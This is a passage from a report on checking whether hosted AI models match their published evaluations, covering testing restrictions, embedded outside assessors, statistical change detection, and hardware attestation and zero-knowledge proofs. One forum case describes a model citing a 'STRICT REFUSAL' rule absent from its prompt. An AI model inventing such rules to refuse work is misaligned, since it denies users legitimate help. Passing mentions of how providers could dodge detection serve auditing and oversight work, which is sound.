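These probes illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is, and the researchers couldn't trace the variation to a cause. For example, anyone can download and serve the weights of DeepSeek V3. If it refuses more often on one host than on another, the first host may have added a filter, written its own system prompt, stored the weights at a lower precision or installed a later release. To find the cause, a researcher would have to change one of these while keeping the others fixed, and only the host can do that. A change halfway through the 30 days is just as ambiguous, because it might come from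 a new snapshot or a new filter, or only from rounding differences in an unchanged system.

Without the link, the researchers also could not tell whether the variation contradicted a published evaluation. If a developer tested its model only in English, unsafe answers in Korean reveal a gap in the testing. If it also tested in Korean and reported good results, the same answers suggest that those results were wrong or that the system has since changed. The researchers would have needed to know which system the developer tested, and under what conditions, to choose between these explanations.

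*the name is not the model*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a similar case involving two routes through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule, although the logged system prompt contained no such rule. On the other route, the model never cited it. The model may have invented the rule, or the host may have added hidden instructions. A customer can't tell which without access to the full prompt that reached the model, but the host could check that prompt in minutes. One forum post is thin evidence about how often this happens.

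### Terms that restrict testing

Outsiders who can't verify the served version from documents might want to test it themselves. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine providers have terms that restrict this. Only Cohere's explicitly mention benchmarking, banning use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict competitive uses more broadly and could plausibly apply those terms to benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

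The count of six therefore includes one outright ban and five clauses that might have the same effect. A hospital that checks 200 letters before buying an assistant isn't building a rival model, so a clause about competing products probably wouldn't stop it. A university laboratory that publishes comparisons and also trains its own models has more reason to worry. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under a competing-product clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. So at least one provider has enforced such a clause, though against a direct competitor rather than an auditor.

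Providers that are more open about their documents are not more open to testing. Cohere, which has no chatbot for the Scorecard to assess, has the highest score as a percentage of the points available to it. Meta and AI21, the two lowest scorers, are among the three providers whose terms permit benchmarking.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal *safe harbour*, a rule that would protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower protection already have comparable rules.

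A safe harbour limited to non-commercial testing might exclude a private hospital testing a product before buying it, although the hospital has as good a reason to test as anyone. If testers had to notify the provider beforehand, the provider could give their accounts special treatment, so notice after the test would be safer. The rule would also need to stop providers from closing testers' accounts, since protection from a lawsuit is of little use to someone who has lost access. Even a well-drafted safe harbour would only let outsiders measure the served system, and they would still need the provider to identify which system the published evaluation tested.

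### What companies may know but not publish

Both studies measured public documents, so neither shows how well companies keep their internal records. A provider could store a content hash for every release, link it to every test and still score zero for traceability. Abraham and Bucknall describe a low score as a lack of public evidence, not as evidence of misconduct. Their scores also go out of date quickly. Meta's API was open only to a limited group for part of the study, so Abraham and Bucknall could not verify some of its features directly.

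Companies have some good reasons to keep details private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious users, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Knowing exactly what a filter blocks, for example, would help a malicious user word requests to get past it.

These reasons justify withholding a filter's contents, but they are much weaker for withholding its version. If the hospital's provider had changed a label from "filter 41" to "filter 42" in August, the hospital would have known to rerun its tests, and an attacker would have learned only that something had changed. Competitors might learn from the labels how often the company adjusts its product, but that seems a minor drawback.

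### Assessors inside the companies

An outside assessor working inside a company could check whether a published evaluation matches the served model without publishing confidential information. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic doesn't pay METR and can't veto its reports, but it can require METR to remove some kinds of information.

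With that access, METR could probably find out which snapshot Anthropic tested and which one customers receive, if the risk team can see both. Its first publications under the arrangement deal with other questions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how far the findings rest on evidence they cannot see.

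The same naming problem can arise even with this much access. In its main finding, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from "July 15th models" was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Customers can't use that label in an API request, so they would need a list of the snapshots it covers to connect the finding to a product.

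Assessors with less access depend more on the company's account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under METR's earlier terms and saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. Reviewers with this access can find faults in the report's argument, but they can't check that the snapshot it describes is the one being served.

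OpenAI chose a narrower arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, the assessors named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which they may receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their own work in more detail.

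| Assessor | What it can examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, evaluation results and monitoring systems | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
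| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | Six weeks from early December; no published results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo and METR could use this access to confirm which checkpoint produced which test result, which would be valuable because a system card may combine results from several checkpoints. But the access OpenAI describes doesn't explicitly include records of which snapshot, filter and system prompt customers receive. The company's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. "Source code" might include the software that serves customers, but the quoted terms don't specify whether it does, or whether an assessor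 may publish a snapshot's identifier or hash.

Transluce's terms are clearer about the process. OpenAI decides on any request for further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce could therefore ask to see the serving records, and readers would learn if OpenAI refused. Its public findings will cover only released models, so it could usefully name the snapshots.

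Apollo's terms could make an unfavourable discovery hard to publish. If an engineer mentions that customers have been receiving a different snapshot from the one in the system card, Apollo can't publish this based on the conversation alone. It needs a formal attestation from OpenAI or its own independent evidence, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

The assessors also have good reason to focus on earlier stages. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. A model could do serious damage inside a company long before then. But a hospital needs to know what happens after the final checkpoint, when the provider adds filters, changes prompts and moves aliases.

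Assessors could cover that stage too. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the commitments that leading AI companies made in September 2026 include access to deployment as well as to training and evaluation. Apollo proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. A good claim to test would be that the model served under a given name is the one in the system card. An assessor could compare the hashes of the weights, filter and system prompt in the evaluation record with those on a sample of servers, then publish the snapshot's name, the date and whether the hashes matched.

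Such a check would reveal almost nothing confidential, but the assessor would have to repeat it. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI end in January, so even if Transluce checked the filter, its finding would not cover a replacement installed in February.

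## Detecting a change by querying the model

A customer can check a hosted model far more often than an assessor can visit the provider. Anyone with ordinary access to an *endpoint*, the address where software sends its requests, can send it the same prompts every week and compare the replies. Replies vary even when the system has not changed, so the tester has to compare many old replies with many new ones, which requires having saved the old ones.

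### Reference samples

A *reference sample* is a set of replies from the evaluated version, stored with the prompts and settings that produced them. When a model's weights are public, a tester can produce a reference sample at any time. The hospital's model is closed, and *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that statistical tests of closed models can only compare an API with its own past replies. Once the provider has replaced the model or the filter, nobody outside the company can collect replies from the earlier version.

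The hospital should keep its own set, since the point is to check the vendor and the provider. The 200 drafts from the March trial are good for counting errors but aren't ideal for this, because with only one draft per visit they don't show how much drafts for the same visit normally differ. The hospital could instead write notes for 25 invented patients, which avoids storing real records, and request 20 drafts for each, ten on one day and ten a few days later. The difference between the two batches would show how much an unchanged system varies. The hospital should also save the date, the settings, the model name returned with each draft and the number of input tokens billed, as far as the vendor can supply them.

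The invented patients should include some who have taken overdoses or who need controlled drugs. Otherwise the samples might not reveal a change like the August filter, which affects only certain letters.

By September the hospital could recover only part of what it had failed to save. Until the shutdown date, it could use new drafts from the March snapshot as a reference for the model, but those drafts would pass through the August filter, so they would not represent the system the committee approved.

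Reference samples also go out of date. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) notes that most methods of checking an API need many reference replies, which are costly to collect, and that testers have to collect them again after each update. This is a serious burden for someone who monitors hundreds of models, but a hospital that approves a new version once or twice a year would probably spend less on 500 short drafts than on an hour of a doctor's time.

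### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats the comparison as a *two-sample test*. The tester takes one set of replies from a reference and another from the API, and tests whether both could have come from the same *distribution*, meaning the same possible replies with the same probabilities. The reference can be a model with public weights or the same API at an earlier date, which is what the hospital would use.

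The test measures the gap between the two sets with a quantity called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two different replies from the reference, and y and y′ are two different replies from the API today, all to the same prompt. The function k, called a *kernel*, scores how similar two replies are, and E means the average over all pairs. The first term measures how similar the reference replies are to each other, the second does the same for today's replies, and the third compares replies across the two sets. If nothing has changed, the reference replies resemble today's replies as much as they resemble each other, so the terms cancel and the MMD is zero. With several prompts, the tester averages the result over them.

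Gao and colleagues tried several kernels and got the best results from a simple one, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

k(x, y) = number of positions i where xᵢ = yᵢ

Suppose the hospital has two replies from March and two from September, each cut to four words. The March replies are "Thank you for referring" and "Thank you for sending". The September replies are "Many thanks for referring" and "Many thanks for sending". Dividing each count by four gives a score between 0 and 1.

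| Pairs compared | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The two March replies | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| The two September replies | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Each March reply with each September reply | 2/4, 1/4, 1/4, 2/4 | 0.375 |

MMD = 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.75

To judge whether 0.75 is large, the tester pools the four replies, ignores their dates and splits them into two pairs in every other possible way. One of these splits gives 0 and the other gives −0.75, since an estimate from so few replies can be negative. The real split has the highest value of the three, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so four replies are too few to settle the question. With 250 replies on each side, there are too many splits to try them all, so the tester tries perhaps 1,000 at random. The *p-value* is the share of these splits with an MMD at least as large as the real one. If the tester reports a change whenever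 the p-value is below 5%, about one in 20 tests of an unchanged system will give a false alarm.

A test's *power* is the share of real changes it detects. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the median power was 77.4% across several open models and kinds of change. The changes included storing the weights in fewer bits and adding a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.

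Those simulations compared tokens, but many APIs return plain text, so the tester has to compare characters, which weakens the test. The table shows how often the character-based test detected that the original Llama-3.1 8B had been replaced.

| What replaced Llama-3.1 8B | Share of tests that detected it |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini or OLMo 7B | 100% |
| A 4-bit copy of the same model | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B, its predecessor | 76% |
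| Llama-3.1 70B, its larger sibling | 75% |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| An 8-bit copy of the same model | 7% |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, detecting the 8-bit copy 7% of the time is hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test was fairly lenient, because an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI. The results are more than two years old and don't show how these companies serve models now, but they show that an outsider can find such differences for less than a dollar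 per audit.

### Tracking token probabilities

Hourly checks on many endpoints become expensive, even at a dollar each. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost by using the log probabilities that some APIs return for the few most likely tokens at each position in a reply. A tester who can read these probabilities directly needs very few replies, instead of the many needed to estimate them from the chosen tokens alone.

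The tester sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token of output with its log probabilities. After repeating this several times, the tester averages the log probability of each token that appeared and compares the averages with earlier ones:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the earlier average for token i, bᵢ is the new average, and n is the number of tokens. Averaging is necessary because the figures vary slightly even when the system has not changed.

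The researchers tried this on 290 altered copies of five small open models. Some copies differed from the original by only one step of fine-tuning. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, and Model Equality Testing had 0.670. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents with probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

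The method's main weakness is that it needs access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned them, and a provider can switch the feature off. The method also relies on a single token after a meaningless prompt, so it would almost certainly miss a new filter for letters about overdoses.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which needs no log probabilities. It searches for prompts, called *border inputs*, at which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. Rounding differences then make the model choose sometimes one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. A slight change to the weights is usually enough to break the tie, and one of the tokens disappears from the replies.

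For each endpoint, the tester collects 50 replies to each of five border inputs, then requests three new replies to each at every check. If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two tokens for an input, all three new replies will be the same token one time in four. This happens on all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks, because (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024. In the researchers' tests, this method reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year.

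Researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how thoroughly they searched. The method fails when a model reasons before it answers and the API hides the reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token. Border inputs also differ from model to model, so the vendor would have to find them while the approved version is still running.

### Single-token fingerprints

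Probability tracking and border inputs are designed to detect any change, however small. A *fingerprint* instead tests whether the model behind an endpoint is the one its name suggests.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies language models by how they fail to choose at random. When Bruckner asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. He put ten such questions, on subjects including colours, animals and coin flips, to 165 models in four languages. Each model's 40 sets of answers form its fingerprint. To check an endpoint, the tester collects answers from it, measures how far they are from a fingerprint taken from a trusted source, and accepts the endpoint if the distance is below a threshold.

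Raising the threshold rejects fewer genuine models but accepts more impostors. When the threshold was set so that the two error rates were equal, each was 7.3% with all 40 questions and 10.6% with eight questions, or about 120 requests. Collecting the full set of answers cost an average of 21 cents per model.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Bruckner's genuine cases compared two halves of one collection, gathered over the same period from the same mix of providers. When he compared the same model at different providers, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Ten of the 34 same-model pairs were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner overstates this result when he says these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, because the most similar 5% are not typical. He adds that harmless causes, such as an updated model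 or openly reduced precision, could explain the gaps.

The method needs only text, but the tester must be able to turn off the model's reasoning, which rules out models that always reason first. The experiments also compared different models and providers, not slightly altered versions of one model. The hospital could use a fingerprint to notice that the alias had moved to a very different model, but should not rely on it to detect a minor update.

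### Tool-choice probes

The hospital's assistant uses a tool to look up the family doctor's address, and many other products use tools much more. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by which tool it picks when several would do equally well. A typical probe asks the model to schedule a meeting and offers it several calendar tools with different names. The tester shuffles the order of the tools, repeats each of 20 probes 50 times, and compares how often the model picks each tool with how often the reference does. The comparison uses the MMD again, with a kernel that scores 1 if two choices match and 0 if they don't.

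Across 36 models, the test told all 630 pairs apart and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. It takes 1,000 requests, costs less than a dollar, and works even if the API returns only the tool call.

The tool-choice test's main advantage is that changes to the system prompt rarely affect its result. Wang and colleagues changed only the system prompt of five models, in three ways each. Model Equality Testing wrongly indicated a different model in ten of the 15 cases, and for three of the five models, a system prompt of a single space was enough to cause the error. The tool-choice test made the error in one case. Fifteen cases are too few to estimate either test's error rate precisely, but the difference is large.

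Whether those ten reports count as false alarms depends on what the tester wants to know. For an auditor who suspects a reseller of swapping models, a new system prompt is irrelevant. The hospital approved a whole configuration, so it would want to know about the July prompt edit, which the tool-choice test would probably have missed. Model Equality Testing would suit the hospital better because it is sensitive to the prompt.

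Wang and colleagues also used a simple check for hidden system prompts. Most APIs report how many input tokens they processed. If the tester counts the tokens in the request and the provider reports 25 more, the provider has probably added text. Five of the nine OpenRouter endpoints the researchers tested closely showed such an excess. The hospital's vendor could run this check on every request at no extra cost if it knows how the model splits text into tokens.

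The detection rates below are not directly comparable because they come from experiments with different tasks. Probability tracking and border inputs were tested on detecting slight alterations, while the fingerprints and tool-choice probes were tested on telling different models apart.

| Method | What the tester needs | Requests per check | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text and a reference sample | 250 | Median of 77% when comparing tokens | 5%, set by the tester; 10 of 15 when only the system prompt changed |
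| Probability tracking | Log probabilities, now and from before | 10 | AUC of 0.915 | Depends on the threshold |
| Border inputs | Text at temperature zero and prompts found in advance | 15 | AUC of 0.9 | Depends on the threshold |
| Single-token fingerprints | Text with reasoning off and a trusted reference | About 600, or 120 for the short version | 93%, or 89% for the short version | 7%, or 11% for the short version |
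| Tool-choice probes | Tool calls and a trusted reference | 1,000 | 630 of 630 pairs of models | 0 of 36; 1 of 15 when only the system prompt changed |

### How ordinary variation hides small changes

These tests are less reliable when the change is subtle or affects only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several software-only methods against a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model. Models from different families were easy to tell apart, but telling a model from a lower-precision copy of itself was hard and can take far more queries than most customers would send. Benchmark scores barely changed. Log probabilities gave the clearest signal, but they also varied with hardware and software. A provider could also escape detection by sending only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model.

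Ordinary variation in serving also makes a change harder to detect. When Cai and colleagues switched off random word choice and compared commercial services with a copy of the same model that they ran themselves, the replies never matched exactly. Honest providers also choose different default settings, often without documenting them. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that if a tester compares a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, an honest provider's change of settings looks like a model substitution. The tester can allow for this by raising the threshold for reporting a change, but then small real changes also go undetected.

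*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measured this trade-off. The company's researchers raised the thresholds until the tests no longer flagged the usual range of legitimate settings, then replaced 10% of a model's replies with those of another model. With 200 requests, Model Equality Testing never detected the replacement. In a separate check with its usual ten replies per prompt, it missed replacements of up to 25%. The company's own method caught a 10% replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but it needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on a closed model.

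Faults can also affect only some requests. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a test with 200 requests would have encountered it once or twice, too few for any statistical method to distinguish from chance. When the fault peaked at 16% of requests, the same test would have encountered it about 32 times and might have detected it.

The hospital should also keep its invented visits private, so that the provider can't recognise them and send only those to the old model.

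### False alarms under daily monitoring

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a single audit before signing a contract. If the hospital runs it every day on a system that never changes, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year, because 365 × 0.05 ≈ 18. The chance of at least one in the first 30 days is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Chauvin and colleagues used probability tracking to check 189 endpoints every hour and found 37 suspected changes, fewer than one per endpoint per year. If real changes are that rare, a daily test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 20 false alarms for each one, and staff would soon stop investigating.

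The hospital could reduce false alarms by using a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, it would need a daily false-alarm rate of 0.05 / 365, or about one in 7,300. The test would then have to try many more than 1,000 random splits, since 1,000 splits can't establish a p-value that small. This takes more computing but no more requests to the model. In their hourly checks, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if the score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. Stricter rules like these miss smaller changes.

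Another remedy is to wait for the alarm to repeat, since a real change usually lasts longer than a chance fluctuation. Three false alarms in a row have a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000, if the daily results are independent. A change that the test catches on 80% of days would produce three alarms in a row after about five days on average. That delay seems acceptable for letters that a doctor reads before signing, but might not be for a system that acts alone.

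The daily checks are not fully independent, though, because they all use the same reference sample. If the March drafts were unusually alike, every later batch would look slightly different from them, and false alarms would come in runs. This is a good reason to collect more reference replies than a single test needs, especially as the hospital can't add to them after the model changes.

Statisticians have studied for decades how to detect a shift in quality on a factory production line. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to language models. The monitor keeps a running measure of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when that measure exceeds a limit. A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a real change.

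*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind, Stability Monitor. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests to an endpoint and compares the replies with a baseline. It converts the p-value from each comparison into an *e-value*, a score that averages no more than 1 if nothing has changed, and combines the scores over time. Combining them correctly can keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the monitor checks. In trials, the system detected a new model, different serving software and lower precision at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

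After an alarm, Stability Monitor uses the latest replies as its new baseline. That is sensible for logging a series of changes, but the hospital should also keep comparing new replies with the March sample, just as it should compare error rates with those of the last approved version.

### What a detected difference means

An alarm shows that the replies have changed by more than chance would explain, but it doesn't identify the cause. One change that Chauvin and colleagues found with border inputs matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. When Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint at the company Parasail, staff there said that a machine had failed and they had moved the model to another hardware supplier. At a third company, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model raised an alarm, which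 suggests constant variation in how the company served it rather than a long series of new models.

Often only the provider can explain an alarm, and it may not want to. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about changes suggested by probability tracking. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details. One of the latter, Nebius AI, did say that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can say how many of the 37 suspected changes were real.

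The hospital can narrow down the cause if the vendor keeps a second reference sample, taken directly from the provider's API without the vendor's system prompt. If the letters change but the direct replies don't, the vendor's software or prompt is the likely cause. If both change, the provider is probably the cause, although a new model, filter or chip could look the same from outside. Wang and colleagues advise auditors to check the provider's documented settings and other evidence, such as token counts, before accusing anyone of substitution. Firmer proof of what is running requires the provider's cooperation, for example through trusted hardware.

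A larger difference isn't necessarily more harmful. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their scores on a programming test and found only a moderate relationship, with the MMD accounting for about 39% of the variation in the score differences. Starting every letter with "Many thanks" instead of "Thank you" can produce a large MMD without affecting patients, while occasionally leaving out a drug allergy may produce a tiny one.

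None of these methods measures errors or harm, so an alarm is a reason to rerun the tests that do, as one would after any known change. The June snapshot would probably have set off an alarm even if it had halved the rate of serious errors. The doctors would still have had to read a new batch of letters to find out whether the quality had improved or worsened.

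## Proving what is running with hardware and cryptography

A customer who queries a model can detect that its replies have changed, but only the provider can prove what is producing them. The provider has two main ways to do this. In *remote attestation*, a processor signs a report on the software it has loaded. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the provider proves mathematically that a model with a known identifier produced a given reply, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

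### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation relies on an *enclave*, a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Suppose the hospital's model provider runs its model in an enclave, and the vendor wants to compare that model with the approved manifest, c45e206b. The steps below combine the accounts in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) and *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026).

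1. The chip maker burns a secret number into each processor during manufacture. The processor derives a private signing key from it, and the chip maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The provider starts the enclave. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that serves the model. That program then hashes the weights as it loads them.
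3. The vendor sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains the hashes, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just created.
4. The vendor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. The random number shows that the report is new and not a copy of last month's. The vendor then compares the hashes with the manifest, which lists 4be190c7 for the weights and 71ccd3f5 for the serving software.
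5. If everything matches, the vendor encrypts the visit notes so that only the software it has just checked can read them.

The vendor also has to know what the software with those hashes does. If its source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can rebuild it and check that the hash matches. Trask and colleagues point out that the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are closed source, so the vendor has to trust the chip maker for those.

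Closed weights are harder to verify because nobody outside the company can recompute their hash. As Imamura explains, the verifier learns only that something with that hash is running. The hash becomes informative once somebody connects it to test results.

### Signing an evaluation result

An enclave can make that connection by running the evaluation itself. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system in which the developer sends encrypted weights to an enclave and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement for a public log:

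audit statement = sign[H(weights), H(test code), H(test data), result]

Customers later use the model in another enclave, which refuses to start if the weights don't match the hash in the log. It signs each reply:

reply statement = sign[H(weights), prompt, reply, result]

If the same weights hash appears in both statements, the customer knows that the tested model produced the reply. The auditor cannot see the weights, the developer cannot see the questions, and the log contains only hashes and the overall result. The auditor shares its code and questions with a regulator, who can judge the quality of the test.

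The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The prototype was very slow because Nitro has no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run large models.

| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
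| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that ratio is for the middle column of their table. By their prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, since the enclave's protection slowed the model by only about a tenth.

Newer chips remove most of this overhead. NVIDIA's H100 GPU can extend the enclave to the GPU. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced Llama-3-8B's throughput by 15% with one request at a time, but by only 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy provider operates. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. Schnabl and colleagues had warned that protected GPUs could not work in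 groups, which ruled out the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips can work in groups because they also encrypt the links between GPUs.

In the 2025 design, if a model is too large for the enclave, the developer can have an enclave make a 4-bit copy and sign a statement linking its hash to the original's. The auditor then tests the copy, and customers receive the original with the copy's score. Lower precision can change which requests a model refuses, so the score may not reflect how the original behaves, even if the signatures are valid.

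Two follow-ups appeared in late 2026. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or the software nonprofit OpenMined, tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an H100 enclave on Google's cloud. The questions, which no model had processed before, came from a reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate. Staff at AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI, encrypted the questions and graded the answers, so Google never saw the questions or the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

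The pilot shows that a large developer will put closed weights into such a system, but the paper discloses gaps. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran alongside its questions, because some of Google's code was proprietary. Google also signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave normally protects its users from a dishonest cloud company, but here the cloud company also owned the model being tested. The paper's figure of less than 5% for the enclave's overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from measurements in the pilot. The enclave shut down afterwards, and nothing connected the result to the version of Gemini that customers use.

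Imamura's design would make that connection. An enclave tests the weights once and signs the score together with the weights' hash. Each server that later runs the model hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in its own report, so one evaluation can cover any number of servers. Imamura has not yet built this for language models, and the working prototype checks Python scripts for security flaws.

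### How zero-knowledge proofs work

A zero-knowledge proof does not require a trusted chip. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, such as a hash of the weights, H(W). It then runs the model on a question *x*, gets the reply *y*, and computes a proof that some set of weights with that hash turns *x* into *y*. The verifier needs only *x*, *y*, H(W) and the proof.

It may seem odd that anyone could check billions of calculations without repeating them. A simpler problem gives the idea. Suppose a supplier multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the answer C. The customer picks a random list of numbers, *r*, and tests whether

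A × (B × r) = C × r

This check takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and if C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Running a language model consists mostly of such multiplications. Proof systems extend the check to the rest of the model and hide the tables from the person checking.

Earlier papers had briefly suggested using such proofs for evaluations, and South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) worked out the first full scheme in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer proves that its model produced each answer in a test and publishes the proofs with H(W). Anyone can then calculate the score. To keep the answers private, the developer can compute one more proof that covers only the score, though this takes more computation.

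Customers get their replies immediately and can challenge any of them later. The provider then has to prove that weights with the same hash produced that reply. Since the provider can't know which replies customers will challenge, a few random challenges go a long way. If it uses another model for a share *q* of requests, and the substitute's replies can't pass as the original's, the chance that *k* challenges expose it is:

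1 − (1 − q)^k

If the provider diverted 10% of requests, 30 challenges would expose it 96% of the time. In *API-TAIL*'s experiments, Model Equality Testing missed substitutions of that size.

In 2024 the scheme was impractical for any useful language model. The largest that South and colleagues tried had 250,000 parameters, and a proof for a single token took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes). Proofs have since become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a new system and reviews several others, including zkLLM and zkGPT. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, adds a 2025 result for Llama-3 8B, from a preprint that doesn't describe its experimental set-up.

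| System | Largest model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes per inference |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds, without a GPU |
| Preprint cited by noze, 2025 | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token on one processor core |
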